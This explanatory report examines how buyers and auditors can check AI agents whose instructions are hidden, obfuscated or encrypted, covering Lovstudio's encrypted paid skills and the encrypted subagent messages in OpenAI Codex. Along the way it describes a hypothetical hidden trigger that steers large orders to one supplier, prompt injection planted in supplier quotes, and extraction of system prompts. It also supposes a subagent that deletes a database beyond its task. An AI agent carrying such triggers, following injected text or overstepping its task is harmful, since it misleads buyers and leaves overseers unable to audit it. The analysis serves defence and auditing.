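# Verifying third-party AI agents whose instructions are hidden or encrypted

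## What an agent configuration is and who can read it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, reading files, calling other software and acting on the results. The model is usually a general one, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and many agents can share it. An agent configuration is the set of instructions, skills, tools and settings that turns the general model into a particular agent, such as a bookkeeper or a travel planner. People now buy and sell configurations. A seller writes one, a platform lists or hosts it, and a buyer runs it on their own data, sometimes with authority to send messages or spend money. The configuration is often closed, meaning that the buyer, the platform or both cannot read its text before or during use.

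Companies, researchers and lawmakers have come up with several ways to reassure such a buyer without handing over the text. How well each works depends on what the text does and where it has to be readable.

### How the text steers the model

A language model has no separate channel for orders. It takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces the next token, then the one after that. The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a model receives before anything the user writes, simply goes at the front of the sequence. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, put this in one line for custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure and OpenAI hosts:

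$$r = f_\theta(p_s \oplus q)$$

Here $q$ is the user's query, $p_s$ is the developer's instructions, $\oplus$ joins the two end to end, $f_\theta$ is the model with its trained weights $\theta$, and $r$ is the response. In the simplest agents, the developer contributes only $p_s$, and replacing it with another text turns the same $f_\theta$ into a different product.

Larger agents get part of their text from skills, which are packaged sets of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how skills load in stages. Each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. When the agent starts, it puts only the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If a request seems to fit one of the descriptions, the model opens that skill's SKILL.md, and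 the full text enters the context, which is the sequence the model is currently working from. The file can point to further files, which the model opens when it needs them. It can also point to scripts, which the agent can run without their text entering the context.

Formats vary between platforms, but "what the model consumes is still text", as Shen, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*. They add that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data once both are in the context. A carefully worded description can therefore change which tools an agent picks, even if nobody runs the skill it describes.

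Suppose a manufacturing firm buys a purchasing assistant that compares suppliers' quotes on price, delivery time and terms, and recommends one. Its configuration holds forty lines of sensible guidance and one more that tells it to favour a particular supplier on orders above $50,000 and give ordinary commercial reasons for the choice. That supplier pays the assistant's seller a commission. The extra line contains a hidden trigger, a condition in the instructions under which the agent behaves differently from usual. A cautious buyer would try the assistant on small orders, where its recommendations are honest and fairly good. Any method of checking closed configurations should be assessed on whether it would catch the extra line.

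### Why sellers keep the text to themselves

Most sellers with a closed configuration are presumably hiding nothing of the sort. Their problem is that anyone who can see a configuration's text can copy it. A rival could reproduce the purchasing assistant with only its forty lines and access to the same model. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, notes that companies spend considerable resources on good system prompts and often regard them as intellectual property, much like source code. Some copying seems to happen. Among the custom GPTs whose instructions Wei and Xue obtained, 119 pairs had nearly the same text, and in two pairs different builders had used identical instructions.

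The economist Kenneth Arrow described the underlying difficulty in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. It applies to a seller of instructions because letting a buyer inspect them also hands them over. A confidentiality agreement helps somewhat, but the seller would still have to notice the copying and prove it, and a rival can always reword the instructions.

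Keeping the text hidden creates a second problem, which George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only for average quality. Suppose half of purchasing assistants are honest and worth $1,000 a year to a buyer, and the other half steer orders and are worth $200. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should offer no more than $600. An honest seller who needs $700 to cover costs then leaves the market, which raises the share of dishonest assistants and lowers the sensible offer further. In the extreme case, only the bad product remains. Reputation, trial periods and refunds reduce this problem in ordinary markets. They work less well against a hidden trigger, because a fault that appears only on large orders may not appear during a trial, and buyers may never recognize a biased recommendation as a fault if it comes with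 plausible reasons.

By Akerlof's argument, honest sellers have their own reason to want some form of proof, because they lose money when buyers have to guess.

Between March and May 2026, the security firm ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories and found 25,000 suspicious ones and over 3,000 that it classed as malicious, or about one in 300. That rate is serious because a skill runs with whatever access its user has given the agent. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the malicious count was roughly 600 earlier in the reporting period. Some of the rise may reflect a growing number of skills. Anyone can download and scan the contents of a public repository, but they need the seller's help to scan the text of a closed configuration.

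### What encryption changes

Encryption can limit who reads an agent's instructions, but it cannot hide them from everyone. A seller who wants to sell the instructions without showing them can encrypt the plaintext (the readable text) into ciphertext, which only someone with the key can turn back. Today's models can't follow properly encrypted instructions; they need the plaintext. A program must therefore decrypt the text before it enters the model's context, and whoever controls that program or the machine it runs on can read it.

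In SIGIL, a system Shen and colleagues built for distributing skills, the model provider runs the loader. When a skill is encrypted, the loader fetches the ciphertext from a registry, decrypts it, checks it against the version that auditors approved, and only then places it in the model's context.

One known technique, fully homomorphic encryption, avoids this by letting a computer calculate on ciphertext and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. On November 30, 2026, the Belgian company Belfort Labs released a preview of Bel-0, a chatbot that runs this way. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), the chatbot uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and produces two tokens per second. That is much faster than *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which needed five to seven minutes per token for a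 similar model on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes more than a day.

Running a model on encrypted text is still far from practical for sellers of agents. Bel-0 costs its maker over 600 times as much as an ordinary model and runs about 70 times slower, according to Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), a French summary of reporting by WIRED. The demonstration also keeps its single key on the company's server, so the company could decrypt the conversations if it chose. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reading in 128 encrypted tokens, roughly a paragraph, took between 22 and 41 seconds on eight graphics processors. A working agent has to read its instructions, its tools' output and the buyer's documents, which often run to many pages. These results are all for models far smaller than the ones that run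 serious agents.

Another problem is that these systems protect a user's question from the company that runs the model, while the seller of an agent also has a secret to keep from the user. Even if someone solved the problems of cost and key arrangements, the buyer of the purchasing assistant would be no better informed, because the line about large orders would still work under encryption.

### Who can read what

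In practice, then, the secrecy of the text depends on who has access to it at the point where it becomes readable. Besides the seller, platform and buyer, the model host also matters here, which is the company whose machines run the model. Sometimes the host is the platform itself, as with OpenAI and custom GPTs.

| | Seller | Platform | Model host | Buyer before purchase | Buyer during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
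| Open skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted agent with private instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not by design |
| Encrypted skill | Yes | Only with the key, or if it reviews the text before listing | Yes, after decryption | No | Depends on where decryption happens |
| Agent inside a TEE | Yes | Only if the seller shows it | No if the model runs inside as well, otherwise yes | No | No |

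The table's row for encrypted skills is the least settled, because who can read a skill depends on where it is decrypted. If that happens on the model host's servers, the buyer may never have access to the plaintext. If it happens on the buyer's own computer, as with some paid skills, a determined buyer can probably capture the text as it passes into the model's context. A buyer who runs the model locally is the model host and can read everything the model receives.

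A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area where a program runs so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. A TEE comes closest to keeping an agent's instructions visible only to the seller. The limitation noted in the table applies to agents that run inside a TEE but send their prompts to a commercial model outside it. Every request then carries the configuration out of the protected area, and the outside host can read it. Remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware platform saying which program is running inside the TEE, lets a buyer confirm that the right program is running, but not whether its instructions favour a supplier.

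In every row except the first, the buyer has to decide whether to buy the agent without seeing its instructions. But "closed" covers quite different situations. OpenAI can read a custom GPT's instructions, so it could at least check them on the buyer's behalf. With an agent in a TEE, possibly no one besides the developer can read the instructions.

In one of SIGIL's four publication types, the skill file stays on the developer's device and the registry records only its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes and does not reveal its contents. (The other types publish plaintext, ciphertext that paying users can open, and ciphertext that only the developer can open.) The published hash serves as a commitment, a value that fixes a secret so that its owner cannot swap it later without detection. For the purchasing assistant, a matching hash would establish that the instructions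 in use in June are the ones from March, but not whether they already contained the line about large orders.

To learn something about the content, a buyer would need another tool, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. A seller could in principle use one to prove that no supplier's name appears anywhere in the committed text, which would rule out the crudest version of the trick.

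### Hidden, encrypted and obfuscated

People use these three words loosely for instructions a buyer cannot read, but the differences matter to anyone who wants to audit the agent.

The host stores hidden instructions as plaintext and the model reads them in that form, but the interface does not display them. Hidden prompts often leak because users can persuade a model to repeat its context. Pape and colleagues report that this has happened to thousands of commercial tools. Encrypted instructions are unreadable in storage and in transit, but once a program decrypts them into the model's context, users can try to extract them in the same way. An auditor who is given the decryption key can read the instructions in full.

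Obfuscated instructions have no key. Pape and colleagues set out to replace a system prompt $s$ with a substitute $s_{\text{obf}}$ that produces the same behaviour and makes no sense to a reader. They start from a random string and adjust it step by step to solve

$$\arg\min_{s_{\text{obf}}} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(s, s_{\text{obf}}, u)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of sample user questions and $\ell$ measures how far the model's answers under the two prompts diverge. In most of their experiments the model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the prompts were about ten tokens long, and $\mathcal{U}$ held 640 questions or texts to summarise.

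They first tried replacing the prompt with other ordinary tokens. This preserved the behaviour but also some of the original wording's meaning: the substitute for an instruction to reply in a pirate accent was mostly gibberish but contained the words "Speak pirate tone". The second version worked better. It directly adjusted the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before processing it. Most of the resulting lists correspond to no word in any language. On a standard set of questions, answers under the obfuscated prompt scored 40 for word overlap with answers under the original. A fresh run of the original prompt scored 37 against the same answers, and an empty prompt scored 18. The team then sent each agent 105 queries designed to extract its instructions. Depending on the prompt, an average of between 2 and 18 queries extracted an ordinary prompt word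 for word, but none recovered an obfuscated one. Only an attacker with full access to both the model and the embeddings could recover anything, and then only fragments such as "pirate accent".

This qualifies the claim that models need plaintext. They need instructions in a form they can follow, even if people can't read it. But the method requires access to the model's embedding layer, which is typically available with open models and not with the leading commercial ones, and the result works only on the model the seller optimised it for. The evidence on longer prompts comes from one leaked custom GPT.

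Obfuscation is attractive to sellers who can use it, but it is arguably the worst of the three for buyers. Even with the seller's full cooperation, an auditor would find only numbers in the file. The seller could also hand over the original text, but the auditor would have to establish that the numbers came from it, and the optimisation only matches behaviour on the sample questions. If the purchasing assistant's samples contained no large orders, the hidden line might or might not survive the process, and nobody could tell which by looking at the numbers.

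### What reading would leave open

Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, so having the plaintext helps a buyer but does not guarantee safety. Anthropic advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source before use, starting by reading its files and watching for code and for instructions to contact outside networks. A buyer who did this with the purchasing assistant as described would find the line, which is written in plain English.

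The same bias could also come from outside the instructions. The seller could put it in a script that drops competing quotes before the model sees them. The tool that fetches quotes could return one supplier's prices without delivery charges. Or a supplier could add a sentence to its own quote asking the model to rank it first. This is prompt injection, where the model treats text that arrives as data as an instruction, and the seller may be innocent. The software company Red Hat points out that prompt injection has no industry-standard fix, and that an automatic upgrade can make a skill malicious even if it was safe when first read. Shen and colleagues describe skills that are each harmless alone but do damage together because they share one context, so a reader who checks them one at a time will approve them all.

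The agent's output depends on the model $f_\theta$ as well as the instructions $p_s$ in the formula above. The same instructions can produce different recommendations when the host updates the model, or even on two runs of the same model, since most systems pick each token with some randomness. Instructions to "compare on total cost" therefore do not guarantee that the agent will do so.

Some controls therefore act on the agent's surroundings rather than its text. Red Hat's recommended controls include guardrails, separate filters that check an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, and sandboxes, restricted environments that limit which files, networks and tools a program can reach. A sandbox could stop the purchasing assistant from sending the firm's quotes to a stranger, but it would not affect the assistant's recommendation, which is the kind of output the buyer paid for.

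A seller who expected people to read the configuration could disguise the extra line as "on large orders, prefer suppliers with proven regional capacity". If only one supplier in the firm's region has that capacity, the effect is the same, and even a careful reader might well think the line is good advice.

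## Paid skills with encrypted instructions: Lovstudio

In April 2026, anyone could install a skill called paid-add from skills.sh, a public catalogue of agent skills run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Its seller, Lovstudio, takes orders through its own website and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The skill's SKILL.md file contained almost nothing about how the skill worked. Lovstudio wrote there that the "real instructions are encrypted", gave a command for decrypting them, and told the agent to treat the output as the file itself and "follow it to the letter".

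The hidden instructions are apparently for adding two numbers. Because paid-add does so little and had only four installs a week, it was presumably a test of the payment system. But Lovstudio put nearly the same wrapper around skills with real uses. Its proposal skill, which drafts business proposals, had 20 installs a week, and wxmp-cracker, which collects articles from WeChat public accounts, had 24. These numbers are tiny, but the wrapper, the helper program and several outside audits are all public, so anyone can trace the sale of an encrypted skill from start to finish.

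### From installation to decryption

The Lovstudio documentation for the helper program, together with the wrapper, gives this sequence:

1. The user installs the skill with one command. This creates a folder on their computer containing the readable wrapper and an encrypted file.
2. The user buys a licence key and activates it, once per device.
3. When a task fits the skill, the agent opens the wrapper and runs `uvx lovstudio-skill-helper decrypt paid-add`.
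4. The helper computes a code from the licence key (an HMAC, which proves that the sender holds a key without sending it) and sends the code to Lovstudio's server.
5. The server checks the code, checks that the licence covers this skill, and returns a decryption key for the installed version.
6. The helper decrypts the file in memory and prints the plaintext, which enters the agent's context.

Some skills also contain encrypted scripts. The helper has a second command that decrypts a script into a temporary folder, runs it once and wipes the folder.

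The agent goes through steps 3 to 6 at every use. In the wrapper, Lovstudio tells the agent not to keep the decrypted text, because "re-running guarantees the user's license is still valid". Nothing enforces this, since it is only a request to a language model. If the buyer complies, the skill stops working whenever they are offline, the server is down or the licence lapses. Lovstudio can also see when each customer uses each skill. A buyer who wanted to run the skill in a sandbox without network access would have to make an exception for Lovstudio's server.

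### What the auditors could judge

Three security companies, Gen, Snyk and Socket, scan the catalogue's skills automatically, and skills.sh publishes their ratings. All three scanned paid-add on 19 April. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *paid-add* (2026) rated the risk medium and warned that because the instructions arrive encrypted when the skill runs, "their final behavior cannot be audited beforehand". Snyk's *paid-add* (2026) rated it critical, for a "malicious code pattern" with a risk score of 0.90. Snyk conceded that the files it could see contained no explicit code for stealing data or running programs, but objected that a seller could use hidden instructions and decryption at run time to deliver a backdoor. Socket's *paid-add* (2026) called the skill suspicious because so much machinery was out of proportion to "summing two numbers".

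No auditor could read the instructions, so all three were rating the concealment. They agreed closely on what they saw but disagreed on how bad it was. Gen and Snyk were also each inconsistent across similar skills. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *wxmp-cracker* (2026) gave a very similar wrapper a high rating in the same minute that Gen rated paid-add medium. Snyk's *proposal* (2026) classed the order to follow the hidden text "to the letter" as prompt injection, but Snyk's scanner raised no such alert for paid-add, which had the same order.

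The case against wxmp-cracker is stronger because part of it does not depend on the encryption. Snyk's *wxmp-cracker* (2026) also flags the skill for obtaining and storing login tokens and cookies for WeChat's publishing site. A thief would want these credentials, but a tool for archiving WeChat articles might also need them to do its job. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to read the scripts that handle them, which are encrypted.

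Concealment is a reasonable warning sign, because people who write malware hide it from scanners in much the same way, and an auditor should not pass a skill they cannot read. But the wrapper looks the same whether the hidden instructions are legitimate or deceptive, so the rating cannot distinguish between the two. A buyer comparing two encrypted purchasing assistants, one with the line about large orders and one without, would see the same warnings on both.

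A critical rating is also a poor measure of how likely harm is. Suppose, for illustration, that encrypted skills were five times as likely to be malicious as the public skills ESET scanned. One in 60 would then be malicious, and a "malicious code pattern" alert on every encrypted skill would be a false alarm 59 times out of 60. A buyer might still reasonably refuse a one-in-60 chance of giving a thief access to their files. But they would be refusing because of what they don't know, and the catalogue has no rating for that. According to skills.sh's *Auditing Skills*, each auditor can give a pass, a warning or a fail. "Could not assess" would have been more accurate for paid-add than the grades Gen and Snyk gave it.

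Some of the suspicion about the phrase "to the letter" is justified. Skills normally point to further files, but telling a model to follow unseen text exactly could make it less likely to question a strange instruction. It is unclear whether the phrase has that effect in practice.

### On the buyer's disk or on the seller's server

The auditors and the seller gave different accounts of where the hidden text is kept. In April, Gen Agent Trust Hub said the helper fetches the instructions from a remote source through a network request. Snyk likewise wrote that the request fetches and decrypts the real SKILL.md. According to Lovstudio's pages, the encrypted file is in the skill's folder on the buyer's computer.

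The evidence favours Lovstudio's account. Its wrapper includes an error message for when the encrypted file "isn't on disk yet", and the remedy is to reinstall the skill. If the server supplied the text, a missing file would not matter. According to the helper's documentation, the server returns only a key. Gen Agent Trust Hub's later *lovstudio-wxmp-cracker* (2026), from 3 May, also supports this account, listing the SKILL.md and two scripts as encrypted with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher. The confusion is understandable because the wrapper mentions "one HTTP round-trip" without explaining what is sent over it.

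The exact version that the auditors scanned is uncertain. The detailed documentation is for release 0.9.1 of the helper, while Lovstudio published release 0.2.0 in April with only a one-line description. The April audits refer to an even older program, lovstudio-activate. But the wrapper for that program, in Lovstudio's *wxmp-cracker*, also put the encrypted file on the buyer's disk, in a different folder. Anyone with a licence could test whether the decrypt command needs the file by deleting it and running the command.

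The location matters because a buyer can hash a local file. Two firms that bought the same version of the purchasing assistant could compare hashes to check whether they had received the same encrypted file. An auditor with a licence could decrypt and read the text, then publish the hash with a verdict that would hold until the file changed. So Gen's statement that nobody can audit the behaviour beforehand is too strong for a local file.

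If a server supplied the text, it could send each customer a different version, or send the honest version during an audit and another one a week later. Skly, another seller of skills, does supply text from a server. According to Skly's *Using Your Purchase*, its program streams the skill's text to the buyer's terminal at each activation, up to ten times an hour. Skly's text is easier to read than Lovstudio's, and the same document shows buyers how to save it to a file. A saved copy would show what a buyer received that day, but not what another customer received or what the server will send at the next activation.

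A hash of Lovstudio's encrypted file is still a weaker check than a hash of the text inside it. In 2018, Dodis, Grubbs, Ristenpart and Woodage showed that an attacker can construct a single AES-GCM file that decrypts to different contents under two different keys. Because Lovstudio's server supplies the key at each use, a dishonest seller using this design could in principle give two customers identical files but different instructions. Both versions would contain stretches of gibberish, so a buyer who printed the text would probably notice. A seller could rule out this attack by publishing a hash of the plaintext, which every licensed buyer could check after decrypting.

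The helper is a larger gap. It runs on the buyer's computer with the buyer's permissions, and whatever it prints becomes the agent's instructions. The command in Lovstudio's wrapper doesn't specify a version, so a new customer gets the current release. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *lovstudio-proposal* (2026) warned that the seller could change the agent's behaviour without updating the skill's files. That seems to be wrong for the encrypted text, apart from the two-key trick, but the seller could change the behaviour through a new release of the helper. A buyer could specify a fixed version in the command and check its hash against the one the Python package index publishes for that release.

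### Who is shut out

A customer with a licence can read the instructions, because the decrypt command prints them in full for a person at a terminal just as it does for an agent. Someone who had bought the purchasing assistant this way could run the command and read every line, including the one about large orders, before letting any agent use the skill.

Encrypted scripts are harder to check. The documented commands will run a script but not print it. To read it, a buyer would have to copy it from the temporary folder before the helper wiped it, or modify the helper, which Lovstudio's licence allows. A programmer could do this easily, but other buyers are unlikely to. A seller who wanted to hide the bias would do better to put it in a script.

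The encryption therefore mainly keeps out prospective buyers, the catalogue and its auditors, who have to make their decisions before a sale. Buyers can inspect the skill only after paying for it. This may be tolerable for a cheap skill, since buyers who read the text before running it risk only the price. But few will read it first, because in normal use the agent decrypts the text and acts on it without pausing.

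### The case for licensing

Most of Lovstudio's skills are free. It keeps these in public code repositories and the paid ones in private repositories. Encryption lets it list a paid skill beside the free ones and still collect payment. The check at each use lets it cut off a licence after a refund or when a buyer has shared the key. Lovstudio discloses the encryption in the wrapper's title and gives the encrypted file's location in the wrapper. According to the helper's documentation, the licence key never leaves the buyer's device. People also routinely buy compiled programs that they can't read.

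That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a security company can take a compiled program apart without the seller's help but cannot do the same with an encrypted file. There is also little reason to keep auditors out, since any paying customer can copy the decrypted text with one command. Lovstudio could give auditors free licences and reveal no more than it already shows every customer. There is no sign in the April audits that any auditor had a licence. Auditors who scan tens of thousands of skills automatically will not buy them one at a time, so the seller or the catalogue would have to offer access for review. SIGIL, the distribution system from Shen and colleagues, has such a review built in.

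### After April

By early May Lovstudio had replaced the old helper with the current one, and the auditors scanned the renamed skills again on 3 May. Snyk's *lovstudio-proposal* (2026) still rated that skill critical because of its hidden instructions. Snyk's *lovstudio-wxmp-cracker* (2026) also kept its critical rating and still described the text as coming from the server. Gen lowered its rating of wxmp-cracker from high to medium, although the package still had encrypted instructions and scripts. The audits of 19 April appear to be the latest for paid-add, which Lovstudio's *paid-add* listing still offered in encrypted form.

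The seller's business seems to have grown. In one undated count, the directory page *lovstudio/skills* lists 20 free and 6 paid skills, while its category totals add up to 57 free and 12 paid, assuming no skill is counted twice. Buyers of the paid skills now have to redeem credits.

The catalogue's published rules do not rule out such skills. In *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, Vercel promises to hide skills "flagged as malicious" from search results and the leaderboard, and to warn anyone who opens such a skill's page directly. Its installer also displays the risk ratings before adding a skill. The announcement does not specify which rating counts as a flag, or whether one auditor out of three is enough, so it is unclear whether Snyk's critical ratings affected where Lovstudio's skills appeared. Under skills.sh's *Terms of use*, the catalogue does not host the skills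 it lists, but it will honour reasonable requests to remove those that break its policies.

ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, has a stricter written policy. OpenClaw's *API and trust* bans obfuscated installation commands and descriptions that hide what a listing needs to run. Lovstudio could fairly answer that its wrapper openly names the helper and the licence, but a reviewer could reply that nobody can tell what else the skill needs before paying to decrypt it.

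## Encrypted instructions between agents: OpenAI Codex in 2026

Customers of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can't print the instructions that its agents send one another, whereas anyone who buys a licence for a Lovstudio skill can print its hidden instructions. Codex edits files and executes commands on a developer's computer, while the language model directing it runs on OpenAI's servers. For a large job, the main agent can start subagents, which OpenAI's *Subagents* defines as delegated agents that each handle a specific task. One might rewrite an interface while another writes the tests. The main agent sends each subagent its instructions in a written message, and until June 2026 Codex kept a readable copy of that message in the session history on the customer's machine.

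*Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) compares a log entry before and after the change. The old entry contains the sentence "Review the authentication changes and report regressions," and the new one has ciphertext in its place.

### How the message travels

The main agent's model runs on OpenAI's servers, where it writes the subagent's task as part of a tool call. The call can start a subagent, send it a message or give it more work. OpenAI's Responses API, through which programs use its models, encrypts the task before the call reaches the customer. Codex saves the ciphertext and leaves the field that used to hold the readable text empty. To start the subagent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back to the API. OpenAI's servers then decrypt it and put the plaintext into the subagent's context.

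OpenAI's models still work on plaintext, although the first headline on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, gave some readers the impression that they now computed on ciphertext, as Bel-0 does. With a Lovstudio skill, the buyer's computer has both the key and the ciphertext. With Codex, only OpenAI's servers have both, so OpenAI can read every message and the customer can read none. The Codex program is open source, and it contains no code that could recover the text.

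### Versions, models and failures

OpenAI merged the change into Codex's public code on 5 June and released it three days later in version 0.138.0, according to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog for Codex users. The change applied only to MultiAgentV2, a newer protocol for coordinating agents. The older protocol still used plaintext, so at first customers could avoid the encryption by staying with it.

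On 4 July a user reported that the GPT-5.5 model used the new encrypted protocol even after they had switched it off. On 14 July OpenAI made the protocol the default in version 0.144.4. Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) records that OpenAI merged another change the same day, which removed the task text from Codex's list of running agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI then apparently moved GPT-5.5 back to the readable protocol. That left encryption compulsory for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, while the smallest, Luna, still sent plaintext.

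The new protocol was also unreliable. Several developers reported that subagents failed to start work because the server could not decrypt their instructions, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. When this happens, the customer cannot resend the task by hand because they don't have the text. Vaughan's *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* describes an earlier fault in which turning on the protocol caused an error at every turn on certain types of account.

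On 13 June Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened a GitHub issue, *Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026), asking OpenAI to restore a readable local copy. Vaughan reported that an OpenAI contributor declined, calling the protocol "under development". Two days after that report, Vaughan (2026) wrote that OpenAI had still not officially responded, presumably not counting the contributor's remark. OpenAI had not adopted Remizov's code as of version 0.145.0, according to Vaughan's *The Multi-Agent V2 Governance Playbook* (2026).

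By November OpenAI was offering the same arrangement to developers who build their own agents. Its guide to the API's multi-agent feature, as it stood on 22 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models. The guide describes the messages between agents as encrypted but gives no reason. Its example is a subagent's reply to the main agent, so the encryption now works in both directions. OpenAI's sample code prints each subagent's text as it arrives, so the customer still receives a readable version of the subagent's own output. The guide does not cover the Codex program, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has added a readable record to Codex since July.

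### Why OpenAI might hide the text

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin wrote on OpenAI's behalf that GitHub issues and pull requests preserve many of the finer details of Codex's design decisions. The pull request that introduced the encryption does not explain it. OpenAI has confirmed the change but has not confirmed any of the suggested reasons for it.

The most popular guess is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. Messages in which a leading model divides up a hard task and instructs other agents would make good training material. The Decoder points out that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had recently been suspected of distilling its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Some Hacker News commenters added that encryption would stop unauthorised resellers, who relay customers' requests to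 OpenAI, from collecting the messages.

The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible explanation. OpenAI's API already gives the customer's program some intermediate results in encrypted form and takes them back with the next request, so that OpenAI need not store them as plaintext. But this is a weaker explanation than it seems, because OpenAI did not have to store the message under the old protocol either, when the customer's program carried it in plaintext. Encryption protects the message from people who can read files on the customer's machine, mainly the customer.

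*Codex Is Still Open Source* also mentions message integrity, which means that nobody can alter a task on its way to the subagent. A digital signature could ensure this and leave the text readable. Protection against copying therefore fits best, because it gives OpenAI a reason to hide the text from paying customers. The exemption for Luna in July is consistent with this, since rivals would learn least from the smallest model, but the API feature now encrypts messages for Luna as well. This is inference from the design, and OpenAI may have had several reasons or a more mundane one.

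### Instructions written during the work

A seller like Lovstudio writes its hidden text before the sale, so an auditor with the key could review it in advance, but Codex's agents write their messages to each other only after a customer gives Codex a job. The model composes each message from the customer's request, the files it has read and the results so far, and it might well word the message differently if it did the same job again. An auditor therefore could not review these messages before purchase, and nobody could publish a commitment to their text in advance.

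An auditor could review the instructions that OpenAI's API automatically adds for the main agent and the subagents. OpenAI publishes these instructions, and developers cannot edit or remove them. They explain how to send messages and start subagents, and state that all agents are equally capable and have the same tools. They are useful to know, but they don't determine what one agent will ask another to do.

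The encryption also prevents the seller of any agent built on this feature from reading the instructions its agents send each other. Suppose the seller of the purchasing assistant removes the line about large orders, publishes the whole configuration to show it has nothing to hide, and rebuilds the assistant with subagents. The main agent now assigns each of three suppliers to a different subagent. It asks two of them to look hard for delivery risks and the third only to summarise the quote. The subagents do as asked, and the third supplier ranks first. That supplier may have planted a sentence in its quote, or the model may have worded one message carelessly. Neither the buyer nor the seller can see that the main agent treated the suppliers differently.

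Subagents can start subagents of their own, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many levels there can be or how many agents a job can create. A request could change slightly at each handover, so a longer chain could take it further from the original, and the customer can't read any version of it.

Even before June, Codex customers received the model's reasoning in encrypted form, a practice that OpenAI documented in May 2025. The compressed records that Codex uses to continue long conversations were also encrypted. One Hacker News commenter saw no difference between the new encryption and the way Anthropic's Claude Code encrypts its model's thinking. *Codex Is Still Open Source* distinguishes the two because reasoning stays within one model, whereas a task sets another agent to work. That distinction seems right. Hidden reasoning can do damage only through actions, which customers could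 previously see. Delegating a task is also an action, but customers can now see that it happened without seeing what the task was.

### What the customer can still check

After a job, the customer has the following evidence.

| Question | Evidence on the customer's side |
|---|---|
| Which subagents ran, and when? | Names, task labels and the order of events |
| What did a subagent do? | Its tool calls, commands and changes to files |
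| What did it produce? | Its text output and the finished work |
| What did the main agent tell it to do? | Ciphertext |
| Why did the main agent choose that task? | Encrypted reasoning, sometimes with a readable summary |

For ordinary coding this may be enough. A developer can read the changed code and run the tests, and whether something is a bug doesn't depend on who asked for it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the limits that customers set on files and network access. These limits also apply to commands, regardless of what the hidden message contains.

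The gap matters when a customer tries to find out why something went wrong. A Hacker News commenter imagined someone investigating the loss of a company's database. The log would show an unreadable block, then a summary of the subagent's thinking that it needed to delete the database, then the command that deleted it. The investigator would know what happened but not whether the main agent had ordered it. The subagent might have misread a sensible request and gone beyond its task, or the main agent might have picked up a malicious instruction from a file and passed it on. Each problem would need a different fix. With the API feature switched on, the investigator wouldn't even have the summary, because OpenAI does not support reasoning summaries with that feature.

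A readable message would not settle every such question, because it may be only part of what the subagent read. The main agent can also pass along some or all of the earlier conversation. But an investigator could at least compare the instructions in the message with what the subagent did.

The encryption also stops a guardrail on the customer's machine from blocking a dangerous task before the subagent begins. The guardrail could once have read each task, but it now receives ciphertext and can act only after the subagent attempts something visible. Costs are harder to check too. One commenter complained that if 20 subagents start, the customer cannot tell whether they are doing useful work or all repeating the same job at the customer's expense.

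OpenAI itself argues in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that security teams need telemetry, meaning automatically collected activity records, to explain an agent's behaviour. Customers can export records that include prompts, approvals and the results of tool calls. Since Codex never receives the plaintext of a delegated task, an export from the customer's machine presumably contains only the task's ciphertext. Vaughan leaves open whether OpenAI keeps a readable version for its business customers, some of whom may be legally required to keep logs.

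### Ways to restore a record

Remizov proposed keeping the encrypted message and adding a readable one. As Vaughan describes the design, the main agent would supply both, Codex would save the readable copy locally and reject a blank one, and the two together could not exceed 8 kilobytes. Remizov also wrote working code that lets the customer choose encrypted messages, encrypted messages with a readable copy, or plaintext.

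This would help with honest mistakes, and storage would cost very little. But the main agent would in effect write the task twice, and the design, as described, doesn't guarantee that the two versions match. A main agent acting on a malicious instruction could send one task and record another. OpenAI could close this gap by having its servers return a copy of the exact text they encrypt. Customers would then rely on OpenAI's servers, as they already do, instead of the model's own record. If OpenAI's purpose is to keep the messages from rivals, though, either kind of copy would defeat it.

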